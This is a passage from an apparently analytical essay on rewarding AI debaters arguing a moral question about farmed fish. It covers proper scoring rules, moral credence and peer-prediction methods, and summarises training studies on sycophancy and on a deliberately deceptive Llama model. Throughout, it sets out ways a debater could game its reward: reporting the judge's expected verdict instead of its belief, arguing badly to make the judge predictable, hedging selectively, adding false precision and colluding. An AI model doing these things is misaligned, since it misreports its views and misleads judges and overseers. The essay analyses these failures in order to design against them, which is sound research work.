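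The judge therefore has to score the premises, so her moral views affect the score again. Wachsmuth and colleagues ask whether a premise is acceptable rather than true, because truth is often unclear. By acceptable they mean rationally worthy of belief for the argument's target audience, which in a debate is the judge.

If a judge scores each valid argument by how likely its premises are to be true together, her opinion of the conclusion limits how high either side can score. This is because a valid argument's conclusion is at least as probable as all its premises taken together. A judge with a credence of 0.40 in "wrong" can't consistently give more than 0.40 to the combined premises of any valid argument A makes for that conclusion. For B, who argues the opposite, the limit is 0.60. A can raise its limit only by raising her credence in "wrong", which rewarding A for the verdict already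 encourages.

Judges could score only the factual premises and the inference. If a debater claims that farms in some country kill fish without stunning them, a fish-welfare expert can check. The judge would also score whether the conclusion follows, but not the claim that it is wrong to pay for fish killed that way. A debater would then lose points for bad evidence or bad logic whichever side it was on.

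A debater trained on this score would learn to put everything contentious into the part that nobody scores. A could say that it is wrong to buy food from any farm with more than a thousand animals, cite a record showing that fish farms have more, and get full marks. B might point out that the moral premise is absurd, but would earn nothing for it. Training could therefore make debaters careless about ethics even if they are scrupulous about facts.

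Judges also need moral judgement to decide which facts are relevant, such as whether the price of salmon or the way salmon die bears on the question. Arguments that compare cases depend on moral judgement too. If A asks whether the judge would let a pet shop keep dogs in such conditions, the force of the question depends on whether dogs and fish are alike in morally relevant ways. Scoring only facts and logic would miss that argument entirely. Facts and logic make more sense as a minimum standard, and debaters should also have to state their moral premises openly so that the judge can at least see them.

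Another way is to score premises by whether both sides accept them. The experimenter could ask people who think buying farmed fish is wrong, and people who don't, to rate each premise without seeing the argument it belongs to. The premise's score would be the lower of the two groups' average ratings. "It is wrong to cause serious pain for a trivial reason" might get 0.95 from one group and 0.90 from the other, and so score 0.90. "A fish's pain matters as much as a person's" might get 0.30 and 0.05, and so score 0.05.

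This deals with the absurd premise about a thousand animals, and it rewards a valuable kind of argument, one that exposes a conflict in a person's own views. Suppose she gives each of three premises a probability of 0.80 before she knows where they lead. To be consistent, she must give at least 0.40 to all three being true together, and so at least 0.40 to anything that follows from them. If she had given the conclusion only 0.10, her views conflict. Even if she resolves the conflict by dropping a premise, she has learned something about what she thinks.

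Its obvious weakness is that debaters would look for premises vague enough for everyone to accept. Both groups might agree that people should treat animals with respect, though one means not eating them and the other means killing them quickly. An alert opponent can point out the ambiguity, and the judge can mark the argument down for its logic. The penalty for moral claims that are ahead of their time is a harder problem to fix. In a slaveholding society, slaveholders would have rejected the premise that enslaved people's interests count equally.

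Philosophers have sometimes tried to avoid this by imagining an audience of all reasonable beings. Wachsmuth and colleagues left this audience out of their taxonomy, noting that other scholars doubt whether anyone can persuade it or needs to. In a debate experiment, someone would also have to decide whose ratings count as reasonable, and that person's moral views would affect the reward.

### Training a model on argument quality

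De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether rewarding good moral arguments leads to better moral judgement. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, on dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model extracted 185 candidate dilemmas and translated the competing duties into logical formulas. A logic solver then kept the 156 in which the character could fulfil either duty but not both, so that Gemma couldn't earn rewards by suggesting an easy compromise. Gemma argued each dilemma from five assigned ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics of duty.

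It then judged its own arguments in a tournament:

1. The model wrote eight answers to the same dilemma from the same framework.
2. It compared all 28 pairs twice, once in each order. The judging instructions went through all 15 dimensions of the taxonomy, but only the overall preference counted. If the preference changed with the order, the pair was a tie.
3. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties turned the results into a strength for each answer.
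4. The reward was that strength minus a length penalty, equal to 0.30 for each standard deviation by which the answer was longer than the average of the eight. Shorter answers gained by the same rule.
5. Training made an answer more likely if its reward beat the average of the other seven, and less likely if it fell short.

Before training, the researchers compared the model's preferences with human ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. For about two thirds of the pairs, the model preferred the same argument whichever was shown first, and it agreed with the human raters on 78.5% of those. Agreement reached 93.3% when the human preference was strongest. By the usual standards, the model was a reasonable judge of argument quality.

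They then tested the trained model on three sets of problems it hadn't seen. One contains moral choices, including 680 ambiguous ones. Another contains 1,391 posts from people asking for advice about everyday conflicts. In the third, the model has to give the moral of each of 709 fables.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places (ambiguous choices) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
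| Gives hedged, indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but its moral judgement didn't improve on any of the other measures. The narrator test resembles a swap test because the model is given the same conflict from each party's side. In nearly half the cases it agreed with whoever was speaking, and training barely changed that.

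The rise in framing acceptance is less certain than the other results because the model scored itself on that measure. When a larger model did the scoring, the rate also rose, but from 54.3% to 58.6%, so the two scorers used very different standards for what counts as accepting a framing.

Training changed the model's style most. Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, its use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, or about a quarter of one after allowing for longer answers. It used "because" and "though" less often, spending less time giving reasons and admitting exceptions and more time deriving obligations. This happened under all five frameworks, so the model had learned a way of talking rather than a moral theory. Among the stylistic features that changed consistently, "must" and "should" were the most strongly linked to reward.

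The length penalty didn't keep answers short either. Their average length grew from 780 to 1,078 words because the penalty only compared each answer with the other seven, and all eight got longer together.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that "the cheapest premise for a verdict is the one in the prompt." If a shopper asks whether she may buy farmed fish given that fish feel no pain, such a model could build a clear, forceful and valid argument on that false premise. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results. It also fits what happened when they gave the original model four well-chosen examples to imitate instead of training it. Changes of verdict fell to 2.1% and siding with the narrator fell to 26.8%, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

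The experiment used one small model, which judged itself, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once, though two variants, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, likewise produced steadier verdicts but no better judgement. No human rated the trained model's arguments, so nobody knows whether people would have rewarded its frequent use of "must". The experiment also wasn't a debate. An opponent with something to gain might have attacked the false premises that the model accepted, provided that the judge gave credit for the attack.

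An experimenter who rewards argument quality could check for this failure. She could give the trained system two versions of a question about farmed fish, one assuming that fish feel nothing and the other that they suffer exactly as people do, and count how often it challenges the assumption before it argues.

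## Rewarding well-judged confidence in moral claims

The model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained on dilemmas became more assertive about ethics without getting better at it. An experimenter could try to prevent this by rewarding debaters for having the right level of confidence. Debaters would still argue their assigned sides of the fish question. Afterwards, each would privately report its own credence that buying farmed fish is wrong, and part of its reward would depend on that number.

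Statisticians have good ways to score such reports when the answer eventually becomes known, as with tomorrow's weather. The answer to the fish question never becomes known, so the experimenter has to compare the number with something else.

### Scoring forecasts that come true or don't

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't make her useful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A scoring rule scores each forecast against what happened, so a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones does better than one who can't.

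The Brier score uses the squared distance between forecast and outcome. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives it as a reward, −(q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Without the minus sign it is a loss, so lower is better. Someone who forecasts a 0.7 probability of rain loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

If the forecaster really believes that the probability is p, her expected loss is

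p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Nothing she reports can change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when she reports p, so she does best by making p her honest report. A scoring rule is proper if no report does better than the honest one. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls the rule strictly proper if every other report does worse.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the natural log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a 0.7 forecast of rain earns ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if it rains. Her expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the score peaks at q = p. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) points out that the logarithmic score can fall to minus infinity, while quadratic scores like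 Brier's are bounded. One rash report of zero could outweigh thousands of good ones in training, so the Brier score is safer for debaters.

Many payment rules that look reasonable are not proper. If the experimenter paid a forecaster her stated probability q when the event happened and 1 − q when it didn't, a forecaster who believed 0.6 would expect 0.52 from saying 0.6 and 0.60 from saying 1, so she would do best by exaggerating.

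Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to grade the human judges in their COVID-19 experiment. Debate lowered the judges' average loss from 0.272 to 0.231, while a single adviser raised it from 0.266 to 0.335. Answering 50% every time would have given a loss of 0.25, which is slightly better than the judges did at the start and worse than they did after debate.

### Paid to forecast the judge

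The obvious thing to score a moral credence against is the judge's verdict. Suppose debater A has a credence of 0.6 that buying farmed fish is wrong, but expects the judge to say "wrong" with probability 0.9. (The fish numbers are still invented.)

| A reports | Loss if she says "wrong" | Loss if she says "not wrong" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.18 |
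| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 |

A halves its expected loss by reporting 0.9 instead of its actual credence. Reporting 0.9 also gives A a better expected logarithmic score, −0.33 compared with −0.55.

Both rules are working as designed. They reward honest forecasts of an event. Here the event is the judge saying "wrong", and A's honest forecast of that is 0.9. Switching to another strictly proper rule would not help, because all such rules have the same best report. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017), a paper on dividing up seats in the US House of Representatives, explains that scoring rules are meant to reveal what a forecaster "really thinks, not what she thinks we want to hear." If the experimenter scores moral credences against verdicts, she learns how the debater expects the judge to rule rather than what the debater believes about the moral claim.

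A can also lower its loss by making the judge more predictable. When A forecasts the verdict honestly, its expected loss is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a judge who is equally likely to give either verdict, and 0.09 for one who will say "not wrong" nine times out of ten. If the judge already leans heavily towards B, A could protect its confidence score by arguing badly and predicting its own defeat. The experimenter would have to reward winning by more than A could gain from doing this.

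Forecasting people's opinions is fine if everyone knows that the number is a forecast. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes training a model to do this by predicting the majority's label and lowering its confidence when human annotators disagree. But a claim that divides people evenly can still be very probably true. In a content-moderation test, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between a model's own confidence and how much human raters disagreed. Training the model to match the raters would therefore have changed what its confidence meant.

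The fish example also assumes that A has a credence of 0.6 to report. Carro and colleagues said that their method of measuring models' beliefs was relatively weak and that researchers have not agreed on a better one.

### What the 0.6 is supposed to measure

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) distinguish uncertainty about moral matters from uncertainty about descriptive ones. In their example, Alice knows exactly how much £20 of bed nets would protect children from malaria, but doesn't know whether she is obliged to buy them instead of eating out. They think people should be at least moderately uncertain about contentious moral claims, because ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree, and people are overconfident on almost every subject where their accuracy can be checked. In research they cite, people who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the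 time.

A debater can be uncertain about moral theories and about verdicts, and the two kinds of credence can point in opposite directions. A's credences might look like this:

| Moral view | A's credence | Is buying farmed fish wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Only people matter | 0.40 | No |
| All suffering matters equally | 0.35 | Yes |
| Animals have a right not to be farmed | 0.25 | Yes |

The view that A finds most likely implies that buying farmed fish is not wrong. Yet A's total credence that it is wrong is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

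MacAskill and colleagues argue against simply following one's favorite theory, partly because the favorite depends on how finely one divides the theories. If A noticed that "only people matter" comes in two versions and gave each 0.20, its favorite would switch to "all suffering matters equally", although A had learned nothing about fish. Its credence in "wrong" would still be 0.60. It is therefore better to score credence in the verdict and treat the credences in theories as an explanation of it.

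Even so, the 0.60 doesn't show how serious the wrong would be. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a person deciding what to do should consider both how likely each moral theory is and how wrong the action would be under it. A shopper would want to know whether A's 0.60 is for a minor fault or a grave wrong, but a score for yes-or-no credences gives A no reason to tell her.

Some philosophers would question whether A can have a credence here at all. Expressivists, also called non-cognitivists, hold that a moral judgement expresses something like a desire instead of a belief. Smith (2009), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, a paper first published in 2002, challenges them to explain moral confidence. He starts from three ways in which moral judgements vary:

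- Certitude is how confident someone is in the judgement.
- Importance is how good or bad she takes the thing to be.
- Robustness is how well her confidence holds up against new information and further thought.

A desire can be strong or weak, and stable or unstable. Stability can represent robustness, but strength can't represent both certitude and importance, because these can vary independently. Someone may be almost sure that buying farmed fish is slightly wrong, but strongly doubt that it is terribly wrong.

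Ridge (2003) replies in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists* that expressivists can use beliefs as well as desires. On his account, calling an action good expresses both a desire to do what a certain kind of adviser would recommend and an ordinary belief that this adviser would recommend the action. Certitude is confidence in that belief, and importance is how strongly the adviser would approve. A's credence of 0.6 would then be its confidence that the kind of adviser it favors would disapprove of buying farmed fish.

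This leaves out doubt about whether one favors the right kind of adviser. MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection to a similar proposal by the philosopher James Lenman, arguing that it captures empirical uncertainty about what the adviser would say but misses the moral uncertainty. Ridge anticipated the problem and answered that it affects only a person's whole conception of the good, where he doubts that ordinary talk of certainty makes clear sense. That answer seems inadequate for the fish question, since much of the disagreement is over whether to trust an adviser who cares about animals. Ridge later proposed that certitude also depends on the strength of the desire to follow the adviser, a view MacAskill and colleagues consider indefensible.

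If Ridge is right, A's 0.6 is about a fact, namely what the adviser would say, although nobody can observe it. If the 0.6 only measures the strength of a desire, there is no fact to compare it with when calculating a Brier score. It is also unclear what a desire of strength 1 would be.

### What an experimenter could check instead

As with argument quality, the experimenter could score only the factual claims, which would catch a debater that is overconfident about evidence. She should choose the claims herself, because a debater that chose its own would raise its score by confidently stating obvious facts, such as that salmon live in water.

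But good judgement about facts may not carry over to ethics. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how far models give in to nudges, such as appeals to authority or to what most people think. For answers that models initially gave with more than 0.9 confidence, the measure of compliance was 41.2% on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and with only six models in the statistical test, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.078). If the gap is real, experimenters can rely less on high confidence to predict how firmly a model will stick to its answer when the question is moral.

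The experimenter can score the moral half of the question for coherence. She asks A for three other credences: 0.8 that farmed fish suffer, 0.7 that buying them is wrong if they do, and 0.2 that it is wrong if they don't. Together these imply a credence of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 that buying them is wrong. If A reports 0.90 to match the judge, she can penalize A by the squared gap, 0.09. But A can escape the penalty by changing the two conditional credences to 1.0 and 0.5, which imply 0.90. Coherence checks catch contradictions and careless lying, but they can't catch a fanatic whose views are consistent with each other.

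Rewording the question makes a harder test, because the debater may not recognize it as the same question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, since replaced by newer ones, on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, mostly within the models' normal inconsistency. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view, or without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3% of them.

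Two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost always repeated their verdict when the wording stayed the same. An experimenter who estimated their confidence by asking the same question fifteen times would have thought them nearly certain. Repetition made the models look steadier than they were, but it was still informative, since verdicts that varied between runs were also more likely to change after rewording.

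The experimenter can also use the credences A gave for the coherence check to test whether its confidence moves sensibly. A's credence in "wrong" is 0.7 if fish suffer and 0.2 if they don't, so strong evidence of suffering should move it most of the way to 0.7. Before A sees any evidence, its expected future credence should equal its present one, as it does here. If A's credence in "wrong" nearly always rises during debates, it should have started higher.

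This check would expose a debater that ignores relevant evidence. Adding a few irrelevant remarks to the debate would expose one that gives in to pressure. But someone has to decide which remarks are irrelevant, and the news that most philosophers disagree with A is harder to classify than a misquoted statistic. Smith's distinction between certitude and robustness is useful here, whatever one thinks of expressivism. An honest debater can have a confidence of 0.6 and be hard to move because it has already heard every argument, so the experimenter shouldn't treat stability as a sign of high confidence, or movement as a sign of low confidence.

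The experimenter could also score A against a better-informed verdict the judge gives later. MacAskill and colleagues suggest something similar in a footnote, treating a change of mind as a proxy for having been wrong. Someone who is 99% confident in utilitarianism and gives it up within a year was probably overconfident. A would still be predicting a person's judgment, as it would if scored against other people's answers, but it would gain nothing from flattery whose effect had worn off by then.

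### Hedges, humility and decimals

Debaters also express confidence during the debate, where it can sway the judge. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier work in which hedged language lowered people's trust and confident language raised it, even when the answer was wrong. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reviews other research in which admitting uncertainty about a fact or number lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when people put the uncertainty into words instead of a numeric range. A study cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found more trust at medium levels of stated uncertainty. A debater trained on verdicts might therefore learn to sound more or less confident than it is, depending on its judges.

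Most of that research concerns facts. On moral questions, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice shifted people's judgements even when it came without an argument. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility at an average of 4.31 out of 6 with an argument and 3.49 without. An unsupported "I am 90% sure" might also shift judgements, which is a reason to withhold the debater's reported credence until the judge has given her verdict.

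By default, language models have tended to hedge too little. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than models did. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked people and models which of two patients should receive a kidney. People picked the less popular patient 17.31% of the time. The equivalent figure for eight models, each answering the same 14 questions 60 times, ranged from 0.24% to 6.19%.

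That comparison is a little unfair, because people can disagree with each other without any of them being unsure. But the models also rarely chose to flip a coin when the researchers offered that option. Further training on a small set of human decisions made the models express more indecision, but they still didn't fully match people in when they were undecided.

A criterion that rewards expressions of doubt could easily produce this result on a larger scale, because the debater would hedge everything. A debater that reports 0.5 on every question is guaranteed a Brier loss of 0.25, which is better than any overconfident debater gets if it is wrong often enough. An experimenter can detect blanket hedging by including some easy questions. *Jagged Judges* (2026) provides a scale from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (extreme hedging), on which opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats all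 count as hedges. If a debater scores 4 both on farmed fish and on whether it is wrong to torture a fish for fun, its hedges carry no information.

Selective hedging is harder to catch. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment outside ethics in which people worked with an AI partner. When the researchers hedged exactly the statements that were wrong, people's acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%. When they instead hedged according to the AI's own uncertainty, some errors went unhedged, and acceptance of those rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. A debater could exploit this by making a show of doubt about the number of fish farms in Norway, then stating as fact that a fish's pain counts for a thousandth as much as a person's.

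Humility can also become a habit of speech. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined 31 answers that one small model gave to trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Every answer included a numerical confidence rating, even when the model declined to choose and so had no verdict to be confident in. The model also gave lower ratings and fewer definite choices when the problem mentioned people's group identities. One of two possible explanations the study suggests is that these mentions trigger a caution the model learned in training.

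Readers can distinguish real doubt from rehearsed doubt fairly reliably. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people read the reasoning that models produced before answering and mark whether the model had seriously reconsidered its view or only hedged superficially. The two readers agreed in 89.5% of cases. A judge could mark debates the same way, giving credit for doubt only when the debater names the consideration that causes it and explains how its answer would change.

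The opposite trick is to add decimal places to sound rigorous. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to treat "almost certain" as 0.9204 and "probable" as 0.6762. A judge might be impressed by a debater that reports a confidence of 0.6137 in a claim about farmed fish. Proper scoring does little to discourage this, since reporting 0.6137 instead of one's true credence of 0.6 raises the expected Brier loss by only 0.0002. An honest debater might prefer to report a range, such as 0.5 to 0.7, but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains that the classical scoring rules apply only to precise forecasts. A simple remedy is to ask the same question in several wordings and keep only the digits that stay stable. If A's credence ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 across wordings, the experimenter should ignore every digit after the first decimal place, and perhaps distrust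 the first as well.

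## Scoring moral claims against other people's answers

When an experimenter scores a debater's credence against one judge's verdict, the debater learns to forecast that judge. The experimenter could instead ask many people the same question and score each answer by its statistical relation to the others. This method, called peer prediction, needs no answer key, and a good version rewards people for saying what they believe even when they expect most others to disagree.

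Suppose 100 judges read the fish debate and each answers "wrong" or "not wrong". (These numbers are also invented.) Before reading, they all think A's case is equally likely to convince 40% of readers or 10%, so each expects about 25% of the panel to say "wrong". One judge then concludes that buying farmed fish is wrong. Her reaction is evidence that A's case is convincing. By Bayes' rule, her probability that it convinces 40% of readers rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so she now expects 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 34% of the others to agree with her. A judge who concludes "not wrong" expects 22% of the others to say "wrong".

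### From matching answers to predicting them

The simplest scheme rewards people when their answers match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a 2004 computer game that rewarded two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better by typing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. The judge in the fish example has the same problem. Her honest answer, "wrong", has a 34% chance of matching another judge's, while a lie has a 66% chance.

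*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes treating each judge's answer as a forecast of another judge's answer. If a judge says "wrong", the experimenter enters a forecast of 0.34 that another randomly chosen judge will also say "wrong". If she says "not wrong", the experimenter enters 0.22. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, then grades the forecast against the other judge's answer. A judge who thinks "wrong" expects a loss of 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 0.224 if she answers honestly. If she lies, the forecast is off by 0.12, which adds 0.12² ≈ 0.014 to her expected loss. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no judge can gain by lying as long as the others are honest.

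The experimenter has to know the 0.34 and the 0.22 in advance, which is a demanding requirement. The judges can also do better by lying together. If they all say "not wrong" whatever they think, each forecast gives a probability of 0.22 to something that never happens, so the loss is 0.22² ≈ 0.05, compared with an average of about 0.18 for honest judges.

Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which players whose pay depended on their reports quickly coordinated on false reports that earned more. Players on a flat fee were more truthful. The game made collusion easy because it had many rounds and displayed the possible earnings. Telling the truth also took no effort, which favored the flat fee. But training an AI system also involves many rounds with a reward after each one, so the result is a fair warning for debate.

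### The Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced a scoring method that doesn't require the experimenter to have advance knowledge. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

A respondent's score has two parts:

- **Information score:** ln(actual share giving her answer ÷ average predicted share). The average is a geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average logarithm.
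- **Prediction score:** for each possible answer, the actual share × ln(her predicted share ÷ actual share), added up over the answers. This is zero if her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

Suppose 40% of the fish judges say "wrong" and everyone had predicted 25%.

| | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicted share | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Information score | ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 | ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 |
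| Prediction score | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total for each judge | 0.42 | −0.28 |

Every judge made the same prediction, so they all get the same prediction score, 0.40 × ln(0.25/0.40) + 0.60 × ln(0.75/0.60) ≈ −0.05. The 40 judges who said "wrong" gain about 16.6 in total, and the other 60 lose the same total amount.

The earlier example, in which judges predict 34% or 22% depending on their own view, shows why honest answers score better. A judge who thinks "wrong" knows that most of the panel disagrees with her and that they will predict a lower share than she does. She therefore expects her own answer to be more common than the panel predicts. In a very large panel, her expected information score is 0.17 if she says "wrong" and −0.12 if she joins the majority. This is what Prelec means by removing "all bias in favor of consensus".

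The truth serum also doesn't reward empty agreement. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are equal, so everyone scores ln 1 = 0. The scores always add up to zero, so a panel can't raise its total score by colluding.

Part of a panel can still raise its scores by colluding. If the 40 judges who say "wrong" secretly agree to predict that only 1% will say it, their prediction scores fall to about −1.18. But they also pull the average prediction down from 25% to 7%, which raises their information scores to 1.76. Each ends up with 0.58 instead of 0.42, and the other 60 judges' scores fall. A judge who tried this alone would lose heavily, because one prediction in a hundred barely moves the average.

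### Surprisingly popular answers

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a related rule, called "surprisingly popular", that picks an answer instead of scoring people as the truth serum does. It chooses whichever answer is more common than people predicted. In the table it chooses "wrong", although 60% of the judges said "not wrong". MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists projects that apply this family of methods to chess, medical diagnoses, artistic judgments and political forecasts.

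The rule makes sense for facts that some people know and others get wrong. Suppose the question is which Dutch city is the seat of government. People who know that it is The Hague can guess that many others will say Amsterdam. People who say Amsterdam may not realize that the question is easy to get wrong, so they expect nearly everyone to agree. The Hague then gets more votes than people predicted.

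In *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, Goel (2023) tried a similar idea on language models by choosing the answer whose probability rose most when the model saw the question. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of one version of Meta's LLaMA-2 from 37% to 58%. On the few political questions, a smaller version's accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. All of these questions had answer keys. Goel left out opinions, noting that a truthful opinion is usually just an honestly reported one.

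An answer to the fish question could be surprisingly popular for reasons unrelated to insight. Perhaps people who think "wrong" rarely say so, and everyone underestimates their number. If a newspaper then reported that half the public thought it was wrong, judges might raise their predictions to 50%. "Not wrong" would then become the surprisingly popular answer without anyone changing their mind.

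### Paying the judges or paying the debaters

An experimenter could use the truth serum on a panel of judges to get honest verdicts. The panel's result, such as the share who say "wrong", would then determine the debaters' reward. Or she could use it on the debaters, by scoring their private answers against those of other models or people.

Paying judges for honesty helps if they have a reason to misreport. A judge who buys farmed fish every week might still say "wrong" because it sounds kind. Lehmann reviews experiments on a similar problem. In one, by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the donation was hypothetical. Those who learned that honest answers would earn them more said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donations were real. In another, by Barrage and Lee, 81% of students voted for a hypothetical donation and 40% for a real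 one. Promising to pay students for honesty lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

These studies mostly tested the effect of promising people that honesty would maximize their reward, because the researchers didn't explain the score. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that the promise may be false, since it holds only if the others are honest and the assumptions behind the score are true. There is some evidence that the score itself encourages honesty. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people saw their running scores but received no such promise, and they claimed to recognize fewer made-up names as the survey went on.

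Getting judges to give honest verdicts doesn't stop debaters from misleading them. If debater A uses flattery to convince a judge that buying farmed fish is wrong, the judge sincerely believes it, and the truth serum rewards her for saying so.

The experimenter should also avoid rewarding debaters for how surprisingly common their answer is. If A's reward were the information score for "wrong", A could tell the judges that hardly anyone is brave enough to agree with it. If this lowered their average prediction from 25% to 15% without changing any verdicts, the score would rise from 0.47 to ln(0.40/0.15) ≈ 0.98. Rewarding A for the share of judges who say "wrong" would prevent this, but it would bring back all the weaknesses of rewarding the verdict.

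### Training a model against its own other answers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested the second use, scoring the models themselves, in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They used the truth serum to train SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, not to give in to users. The training questions were factual true-or-false questions, each accompanied by a user's opinion. For each question, the researchers sampled 64 responses from the model. Every response gave an answer and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". These responses served as the panel, and training made the model more likely to produce responses that scored above the panel's average.

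The researchers then asked the model 100 new questions, with and without the user's opinion. The share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two points, which could easily be chance.

That is a large improvement for a method that never uses a correct answer in its reward. But the researchers ran each version of the training only once, and three of the four other models hardly changed on these questions. The fourth, Phi-3, improved, but the automatic procedure had selected a version that gave the same answer with or without the user's opinion, so the researchers used the answer key to choose an earlier version by hand. Training on artificial examples with correct answers, which is an option when answer keys are available, cut changed answers to 1% and used about an eightieth of the computation.

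It is also unclear why the training worked. Rewarding only the predictions gives the model no direct reason to change its answers, yet it still reduced changed answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full score. When only the information score was rewarded, the model came to give the same answer to everything. A variant that guarantees an honest equilibrium even in small groups didn't help. A simpler scheme called Peer Truth Serum, which rewards a response for matching another and rewards it more when the answer is rare, worked about as well as the original, although its guarantee is weaker. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the bonus for rare answers matters more than the theoretical guarantee of honesty, though they note that the failed variant also gave noisier rewards.

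This training would probably help less with moral questions. If all 64 responses say "not wrong" and confidently predict that the others will too, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 64 give in to the user. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that some models almost always repeat their moral verdicts, so many ethical questions might produce no useful reward.

The score also can't distinguish a model that always says what it believes from one that always says the opposite. If every response and every prediction switches between "wrong" and "not wrong", all the scores stay the same. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to settle on honesty because an ordinary model starts out mostly honest. This is a reasonable expectation for questions about capital cities, but for the fish question it assumes that the model's first answers express what it believes.

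### Predicting one model's answer from another's

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, developed a version of peer prediction for long written answers, where counting identical responses is useless. It works in three steps:

1. A small model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer.
2. The expert reads a different participant's answer to the same question and revises the estimate.
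3. The participant whose answer the expert read earns the log of the revised probability minus the log of the original one.

If A's answer raises the expert's probability for another model's answer from 0.20 to 0.30, A earns ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41. The participants take turns in both roles. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps the expert predict badly informed answers much more than the reverse, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes.

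To test this as a training method, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The participants were four copies of the same Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a 7-billion-parameter model's direct judgments of the answers.

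The method was also good at telling honest models from deceptive ones, especially when the expert was much weaker than the participants. A weak expert relies heavily on the answers it reads, so an honest answer improves its predictions a lot and a deceptive one damages them, while a strong expert learns little from them because it can work out most answers by itself. This is encouraging for debate because human judges may one day be much weaker than the debaters.

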